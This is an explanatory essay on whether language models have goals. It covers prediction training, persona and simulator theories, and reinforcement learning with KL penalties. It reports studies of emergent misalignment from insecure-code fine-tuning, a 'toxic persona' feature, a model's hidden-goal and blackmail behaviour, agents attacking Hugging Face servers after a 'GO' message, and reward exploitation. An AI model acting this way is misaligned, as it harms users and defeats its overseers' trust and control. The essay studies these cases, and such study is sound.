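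If Anyone Builds It then makes a stronger claim, that even pure prediction training would probably lead a system to steer. On this view, the system would need to direct its attention to the important parts of a problem, and it might improve its predictions by acting on the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment. But directing attention is part of calculating, and a system can do it without trying to change anything outside itself. A scientist learns from an experiment because she sees its result, but a network in prediction training never receives the result of anything it does, so the training cannot reinforce useful experiments. Steering might still appear as a by-product of some mechanism that predicts well, but this is conjecture.

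The comparison with evolution has a similar limit. An animal's actions affect whether it reproduces, so evolution directly favoured animals that pursued food and avoided predators. Prediction training has no equivalent. Alexander himself calls the analogy "slightly off" and says next-token prediction is more like the way brains learn by predicting their next sensory input. Evolution shows that a system's aims can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but it gives little reason to expect a base model to have aims.

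Further training can also change a model's function. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber compare language models with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds for children. WD-40, by contrast, is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers seem never to have reformulated it for lubrication. A chatbot resembles Play-Doh because developers have optimised it to answer questions and give advice. On this account, a base model with no further training remains a next-token predictor even if someone uses it to draft letters. But having a function doesn't mean having a goal, since Play-Doh has a function and doesn't pursue anything.

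The prediction stage still matters. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) conjectures that next-word prediction shapes a language model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up much more of the training. Post-training has grown since then, which weakens that reason. But the prediction objective doesn't set a limit on the complete system. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) cites GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin observes that this changed the system without changing the predictor. He counts the result as competence, which he distinguishes from agency, and he doesn't think current models have unified intentions.

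### What "stochastic parrots" meant

People who doubt that language models have goals often call them stochastic parrots. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the costs and harms of building ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. Its central claim about the models themselves is that their training data contains only the forms of language, not the meanings paired with them. A model therefore stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the coherence.

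Bender and colleagues come closest to discussing goals when they write that a model's text is not grounded in "communicative intent", in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's mind. Wanting to convey a thought is one kind of goal, but a system could lack it and have others. A chess engine conveys nothing by taking a queen, but it chooses the move because it helps it win. A system could also understand every word it produced and have no preference about what happened next. Grzankowski and colleagues separate the claim that models are parrots from the claim that they only predict, because parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, while a predictor might in principle use meaning.

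Bender and colleagues argue from the training data, which they say never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They too infer what a system contains from how it learned, but more carefully, because they consider what information was available to it. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of a grid in a model's activations, which is evidence against the claim that such systems have no model of any world, although a small grid is a modest world. Lin points out that "stochastic parrot" was shorthand for a broad critique and became a general theory of language models only after people took it out of that context.

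Text produced without intent can still have serious effects. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

### How a predictor can favour what works

Prediction can also produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. Suppose that reply A, which makes up 70% of the replies in the archive, resolves the complaint only 10% of the time, and that reply B, which makes up the other 30%, resolves it 90% of the time. An exact predictor that sees only the complaint writes A with a probability of 70%. Now suppose that someone puts the heading "Complaints we resolved" above the complaint and asks the predictor to continue. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new information, tells us how likely B has become:

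$$P(B\mid \text{success})=\frac{P(B)\,P(\text{success}\mid B)}{P(A)\,P(\text{success}\mid A)+P(B)\,P(\text{success}\mid B)}=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9}=\frac{0.27}{0.34}\approx0.79$$

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 complaints, 700 received A, which resolved 70 of them, and 300 received B, which resolved 270. B therefore appears in 270 of the 340 successes, or about 79%. The heading makes B the more likely prediction, although B is the less common reply overall and the predictor is still only matching the archive.

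If the predictor's replies work as well as the clerks' did, the heading raises its success rate from 34% to about 74%. A system that selected replies for their results would write B every time and succeed in 90% of cases. If only 1% of the archived replies were B, the predictor would write B only 8% of the time under the heading, while a system that selected for results and knew the success rates would still always write B. The predictor also has no preference for success. Under the heading "Complaints that we failed to resolve", it would write A about 95% of the time.

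In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a system on this principle. They trained the type of network used in GPT models on records of games and simulated robots. Before each action in a record, they inserted the total reward collected from that point on, called the return-to-go. The network learned only to predict the recorded actions. To use it, they entered the return they wanted as a target, ran the action it predicted, lowered the target by any reward received, and repeated.

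In one test of Decision Transformer, an agent passes through three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door that gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Random movements succeed about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated the same runs without the return succeeded 1.6% of the time, and one that imitated only the successful runs succeeded 95.1% of the time. So in this task, asking for success worked about as well as discarding the failures before training. Decision Transformer could succeed far more often than the runs it trained on because a few of them included the right moves.

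Chen and colleagues also asked for returns across a wide range. In some tasks, including the video game Pong, the trained network achieved almost exactly the return requested. A player whose goal was to win would not play badly because someone had entered a low number. The aim of a high score came from the number the researchers entered, and the network could match a low number just as closely.

### Lucky successes and misleading ones

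Conditioning on success also has a systematic flaw, because some successes are luck. In the archive, 70 complaints ended well despite reply A, and the predictor treats those replies as examples of what to write. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how badly this can turn out. In their gambling example, a safe action always pays 1, while one of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the data contains each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 came from this gamble. A predictor asked for a return of 1 will gamble a third of the time and earn, on average,

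$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1\approx-0.17$$

More data doesn't help, since the predictor already matches the data exactly. The data leaves out the losing gambles because those runs didn't earn 1.

They fix this by grouping similar runs and labeling each run with its group's average return. In the archive, every use of B would carry the label 0.9, including the 30 that failed, and a predictor asked for 0.9 would always write B. In the game Connect Four, against an opponent that moved partly by chance, this method scored 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 for ordinary conditioning on the return.

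Averages can still mislead, because a predictor learns what accompanies success in its data, which may not be what causes it. Clerks might have sent B mainly to patient customers, who would have been satisfied with anything. B's 90% success rate would then reflect the customers, and the predictor would keep writing B to impatient customers if nothing in the text distinguished them from patient ones.

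*DT-JEPA* (2026) lists several successors to Decision Transformer, including one that adds demonstrations of the task as a prompt and one that extends the conditioning from returns to future states. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much simpler network matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of movement tasks, which suggests that most of the benefit came from conditioning on the return. The survey adds that asking for a high return favours actions with a chance of a very good result over actions with the best average result. The method therefore finds the best policy mainly where luck plays little part, which is rarely the case when negotiating with a landlord or an angry customer.

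Chatbot users seldom state the outcome at the start of a conversation, but other features of a prompt can carry similar information. If the company's most experienced clerks used B more often than others did, a prompt written in their style would make B more probable. The model would be continuing the text as one of those clerks would. This leaves open whether the aim of resolving the complaint belongs to the model or to the character it is writing.

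## Do the goals in the text belong to the model or to a character?

A prompt in the style of a company's most experienced clerks helps only if the network can tell from the words what sort of person is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a network learns to do this when it is trained on prediction. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles.

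A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy by the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. He concluded that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles may contradict one another, even though each article is consistent with what one author would believe.

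Andreas describes a similar effect with the apparent author's aims. Researchers asked language models questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The network was the same and only the apparent author changed. People's aims affect what they write, so a model can use those aims to predict text even though, as Bender and colleagues rightly say, its training data contains only text.

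### Role play without a player

*Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus, turned this observation into a general account of base models. It calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims as well as rocks, which have none. A character may want to rob a bank, but the network will write his arrest if the story so far makes that likely. Janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goal, including both fools and experts.

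Janus sees no evidence that the network itself has a goal of playing roles well. In Janus's view, this is an extra hypothesis, like treating physics as an agent that cares about moving the planets correctly.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a network can play a character without having settled on a particular one. Suppose a chatbot plays 20 questions and says it has thought of an object. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At any point the model could continue as any one of many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

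They conclude that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. But their argument is mainly about base models. They say the effect of further training is unclear and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues extend the account to post-trained models. In their persona selection model, pretraining (the prediction stage) teaches the network to simulate a wide range of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then makes one character, which they call the Assistant, more definite. If developers reward a patient reply, the network learns that the Assistant is a character who would write it. The theory predicts that training on one behaviour also brings out other traits that usually go with it.

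Some odd behaviour fits the view that the model is playing a character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie and would deliver the goods in person. Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a runaway AI's goal. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the network produced it because it would suit an AI character. The opening words had already given the character a secret goal, so the result is weak evidence of what Claude does without them.

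The evidence from training is harder to explain in other ways. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then replied in German when told to answer as Pangolin, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

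Studies of activations suggest that the Assistant is built from features the model learned in pretraining. In several models, researchers found a direction in the activations along which the Assistant sits near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models. In a separate study, fewer than 1% of the features that researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model, though Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find.

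Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that no ordinary character would show. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was correct, answered "No", and then contradicted itself. They guess that the network models the Assistant as knowledgeable but also as likely to answer "No" to such simple questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. It then plays the role badly, like an actor given inconsistent directions. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can describe almost any inhuman behaviour as bad acting.

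### When bad code makes a bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their reported rates. On eight questions the researchers selected, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways its developers did not intend. The rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security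 course.

The persona selection model explains both results by what the code implies about its author. If fine-tuning worked exactly like updating on evidence, Bayes' rule would give the new probability of each possible character after each example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is competent and honest, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that these characters would include an unmentioned flaw in their code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. After one flawed reply, the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. After three, they are about 0%, 25% and 75%. If the user had asked for flawed code for a course, an honest assistant would supply it too, so the probabilities would hardly change.

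The calculation depends on the flaws looking deliberate. If careless programmers wrote such code as often as malicious ones, the careless character would stay nine times as likely as the malicious one, however many examples the network saw. A supporter of the theory could then have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily, by pointing out that careless people write most insecure code. The bird names are better evidence in this respect, because it is hard to argue that they would make a model sound more modern. Real training also changes the model much less than Bayes' rule would. After 6,000 examples, the malicious character should have been almost certain, yet most of the model's answers stayed normal.

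Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Marks and colleagues point out that the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning used a character the network could already represent.

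The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples of them. A reward carries much less information than a written reply, so they suggest that the model learned broad misalignment easily because it already had a representation of it. A version of o3-mini without safety training sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

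### What else could explain it

The broad change could instead be a side effect. Training on insecure code adjusts many parts of the network, and some of those parts may also affect unrelated answers without representing any character. Nadaf tested these two accounts on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read identical replies twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless, then with one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave him a small set of directions related to the speaker's character. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the character directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

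He also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than concentrating it in one. This fits the persona account, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad character than someone who gives it on one. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not separate the two lessons. And when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's code, the contrast with the educational version did not appear. Misaligned answers made up 1.8% to 5.2% after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

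Results from other models are uneven too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but it cites a test of Qwen3-32B that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code. Across the open models, size and initial alignment helped predict which were susceptible, and models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work suggesting that networks may learn a general tendency to misbehave more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. It also cites a study in which how far a question was from the training data predicted how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. Instructing a model to be evil produced a different pattern, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character.

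If there is a new character, it is not always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad data and asked it about itself. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. The persona account can explain the second group by supposing that the character is a hypocrite, but only by allowing whatever character fits the results.

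These experiments make it likely that representations of character causally influence how some models generalise, but they do not show that a change of character explains the whole effect.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant has goals, the network might have others, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. This view is called the "shoggoth", after a fictional monster that internet drawings show as an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. There could also be a second character who plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, or a story whose plot leads to an outcome the Assistant never planned.

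The network might also be something between the monster and the operating system. For example, it might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The system would then deceive its users without either character lying, because Bob's denial would be sincere and Alice would never be asked. Studying the characters' motives would not reveal the deception.

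Marks and colleagues used a coin toss to look for preferences outside the Assistant character. In their message, a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue writing as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the base model usually gave each about 50%.

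Text prediction alone doesn't explain why a network would predict that a fair coin will favour the Assistant. Post-training therefore did more than teach the network how the Assistant speaks. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network produces. It may also have learned to predict stories that turn out well for the Assistant. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Marks and colleagues remain uncertain which is correct.

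They do give a reason to expect the Assistant to account for most goal-directed behaviour today. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can adapt that ability more easily than it can develop a new one. But reward can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games, so much more post-training could weaken the theory.

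### Written culture in motion

The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell go further than Marks and colleagues in treating the characters as products of text. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), an essay first published in *The Economist* in October, they reject both the "stochastic parrot" and the idea of a machine god. They compare language models to singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could not read, but they performed epics lasting many hours. They recombined stock characters, phrases and situations instead of memorising the words, so each performance was different.

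On this account, training compresses mathematics, programming and nearly everything else that people have written and digitised into patterns that can generate new text in much the same way. An agent's harness sends commands from the resulting story to other software and adds the results to the story. The account also allows a model to do original work by combining ideas from distant parts of the written record and then checking the result. Farrell (2026) says in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* that Shanahan and colleagues played a crucial role in the thinking behind it.

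Shalizi and Farrell use the account to explain how agents go wrong. During an attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent apparently paused after recognising what it was taking part in. It rejoined when another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and its log includes the line "Wow crucial. GO authorisation arrived!" Shalizi and Farrell interpret the message as moving the agent onto a different narrative track. But an agent that was pursuing a goal and waiting for permission would also have resumed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by sending some agents a dramatic message with no authority behind it and others a dull message from someone in charge.

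In their own opening example, Alexander the Great is inspired by Achilles, whom he knew from Homer. He took his role from a poem, but he still meant to conquer Persia. An agent's aims may likewise come from stories, as Anthropic concluded after Claude tried to blackmail people, but where the aims came from doesn't settle how firmly the agent holds them.

### "It is only playing a role"

None of this shows that a system playing a role has no goal. An actor can play a chess champion on stage by frowning at the board, but to beat real grandmasters he has to find good moves. Similarly, a model that plays a persistent refund clerk and actually gets the refunds through must select tool calls that work. Some part of the system has to track the outcome, whether we assign the goal to the network or to the clerk. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent real money to a fraudulent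 account would find "little consolation" in learning that the agent was only playing a part.

A goal that a system holds differs from one that comes only from a role in what makes the system stop pursuing it. Suppose the refund clerk is halfway through a return when the customer writes that the money has arrived. Either kind of system should stop, because the goal has been met. Now suppose nothing about the refund changes, but the harness asks for the next message in the form of a film script. An agent that holds the goal should still try to get the money to the customer, while one whose goal comes only from the role may drop it if clerks in films behave differently. People vary with their surroundings too, so this is a matter of degree. If a role survived every such change, little would distinguish it from a goal the system held.

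*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which is text inside a computer program. The format doesn't make harming people more useful, so the malice looked like part of a role tied to code. In another version, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user mentioned a road trip.

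A role that disappears in one setting may also return in another. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, but the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from programming.

The coin toss suggests that Claude's preference belongs to the model rather than to a character, since it persisted when the speaker changed. But Claude's helpfulness sometimes depended on the format of the prompt. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a data file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

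## What changes when a model is trained on results?

In the company archive described earlier, reply A makes up 70% of the clerks' replies but resolves only 10% of complaints, while reply B makes up 30% and resolves 90%. An exact predictor copies the 70/30 split, even if it is trained on more of the same text. Reinforcement learning can change the split because the training program scores the network's own replies.

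### From a score to a change in the network

The training program gives the network a prompt, and the network writes several answers, drawing tokens at random as usual. A grader gives each answer a reward. The program then adjusts the network's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, and moves on to another prompt.

When a model is trained on human ratings, a second network usually grades its answers, as one did for InstructGPT. This grader is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, which is itself inconsistent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. They add that language models can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. When a model is trained on checkable results, an ordinary program grades its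 answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual version, in which the reward is 1 if a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

The adjustment itself resembles prediction training. McGoldrick writes both kinds of training as short programs, and both call the same function to make a token more likely. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to a text $x$, and $r(x)$ is the reward for it, the average adjustments are

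$$\text{prediction: }\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{archive}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]\qquad\quad \text{reinforcement: }\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The first expression is the prediction gradient, which averages over texts from the archive with equal weight. The second is the policy gradient, which averages over texts the network generated, each weighted by its reward.

We can calculate how strongly each kind of training pushes up the network's score for B relative to A. In prediction training, the push is B's share of the archive minus the probability the network gives it, or $0.3-0.3=0$. The network already matches the archive, so it stops changing. In reinforcement learning, the push is the two replies' probabilities multiplied together and then by the difference in their rewards, or $0.3\times0.7\times(0.9-0.1)=0.168$. This stays positive until the network always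 writes B.

Training programs often compare several answers to the same prompt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one answer in four succeeds, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing from their scores.

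In McGoldrick's program, the reward applies to every token in an answer. If a refund agent asks a question early in a conversation and the refund goes through twenty messages later, that question becomes more probable. Prediction training does not reward earlier tokens for later results in this way. The method is crude, because a pointless remark in a successful conversation gets the same credit as the question. Over many conversations, though, useful questions should appear more often in successes than in failures, and pointless remarks about equally in both.

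### How far training moves the model

If the training program only maximised reward, the best possible network would produce nothing but the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that in practice such training has made models less fluent and more repetitive. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The program then tries to maximise

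$$F(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which policy does best. It starts from a candidate, in which $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. When we put this into $F$, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel:

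$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

The remaining sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each text a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the rewards for A and B are their success rates, 0.1 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Then A gets $0.7\times e^{0.5}=1.15$ and B gets $0.3\times e^{4.5}=27.0$. B's new probability is $27.0/28.2$, or about 96%, up from 30%. The network now resolves about 87% of the complaints, compared with 34% before training and 74% when the predictor was given the heading "Complaints we resolved". Always writing B would resolve 90%, but the larger penalty would lower $F$ from 0.668 to 0.659.

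The result depends heavily on $\beta$. Training raises the probability of B to only 49% when $\beta$ is 1, but to 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.1. The result also depends on how often clerks wrote B. If they had written it only 1% of the time, training with $\beta$ at 0.2 would raise the probability of B to 36%.

A weight of 0.2 is within the range researchers use. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses it in training models to answer factual questions. The model earns one point for an accepted answer, nothing for a rejected one and half a point for admitting ignorance, so guessing raises its average score only when it is right more than half the time. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty in most of their training runs, and used a weight of 0.001 when they tested one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared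 with stopping training early. Since real training stops after a limited number of steps, a model may end up some way short of the formula's optimum.

### Optimising as a kind of updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model providing the prior probabilities and $e^{r/\beta}$ serving as the evidence. The heading in the archive example worked the same way, multiplying each reply's old probability by its success rate. If the reward were the logarithm of the success rate and $\beta$ were 1, the formula would give the same answer, 79% for B.

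On this reading, $\beta$ determines how strong the evidence is. Learning that a reply succeeded once multiplies the odds of B by 9, and learning that it succeeded twice in a row, by 81. Training with the rewards above and $\beta$ at 0.2 multiplies them by $e^4$, or about 55. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model as it was, while a $\beta$ close to zero produces a system that always picks the best reply. The difference between predicting and optimising is one of degree, because there is no value of $\beta$ at which the model switches from one to the other.

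This weakens the claim that a trained model is "still just predicting", because a system at the far end of the scale would select the reply with the best results every time. It also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning must turn a predictor into a different kind of system. Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, while related methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as maximising reward with the penalty. They admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training.

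The "evidence" in this reading, however, is closer to an instruction than to an observation. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. A predictor given the heading still matches the archive, where B makes up 79% of the successful replies, but a model that writes B 96% of the time no longer matches any collection of text that the clerks wrote.

Training on results also handles luck better. In Paster and colleagues' gambling example, a predictor that was asked for a return of 1 took a bad gamble a third of the time, because the gamble sometimes paid 1. Reinforcement learning uses average rewards, which were 1 for the safe action and −2.5 for the gamble. With $\beta$ at 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, the gamble would end up about 40 million times less likely than the safe action.

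### New abilities or better odds

Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, a text that the base model would almost never write can remain rare even if it would earn a high reward. In practice, the network may never write it during training, in which case the grader cannot reward it. It is therefore unclear whether training on results can teach a model anything new. If it only selects among ways of acting that people have already written down, the Assistant character could explain most of a model's apparent goals. Strategies that no one has written down would be harder to explain that way.

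Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on checkable results. They gave each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

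Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. The researchers read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the training methods of the time made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

Later work shows this conclusion was too general. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles based on the video game *Manufactoria*, for which they had invented a new programming language. The base model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary training failed because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to a reward for passing all of them. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but then the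 success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

Cai and colleagues gave models a small number of worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of this improvement came from the teacher that supplied the solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that during standard training some become solvable while others stop being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model has made real gains.

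Getting better at individual steps can also give a model a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a proof has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 44,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed more than once in five, so it can now do a proof it almost never completed before, without learning any new steps. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the similar view that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

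### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

A refund agent trained on results may bring about the right refund in almost every conversation. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this kind of success doesn't imply that an agent wants reward. Reward appears in the policy gradient as a number that the training program uses to scale its adjustments to the network, and the network doesn't have to receive or represent that number.

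Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has just been processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens the computations it used to recognise the rubbish and put it away. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because its training never strengthened any computation about getting reward.

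Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the bin. Similarly, training on refunds would equally favour an agent that aims for a correct database, one that aims to satisfy the grader and one that has learned a large set of habits, as long as all three earn the same score.

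Turner's argument is a good reply to the claim that reward must become the aim, but it doesn't show that reward won't, since seeking reward is one of the possibilities that training would favour. Turner restricts the argument to policy-gradient methods like the one above, and some other algorithms explicitly calculate which actions will bring the most reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

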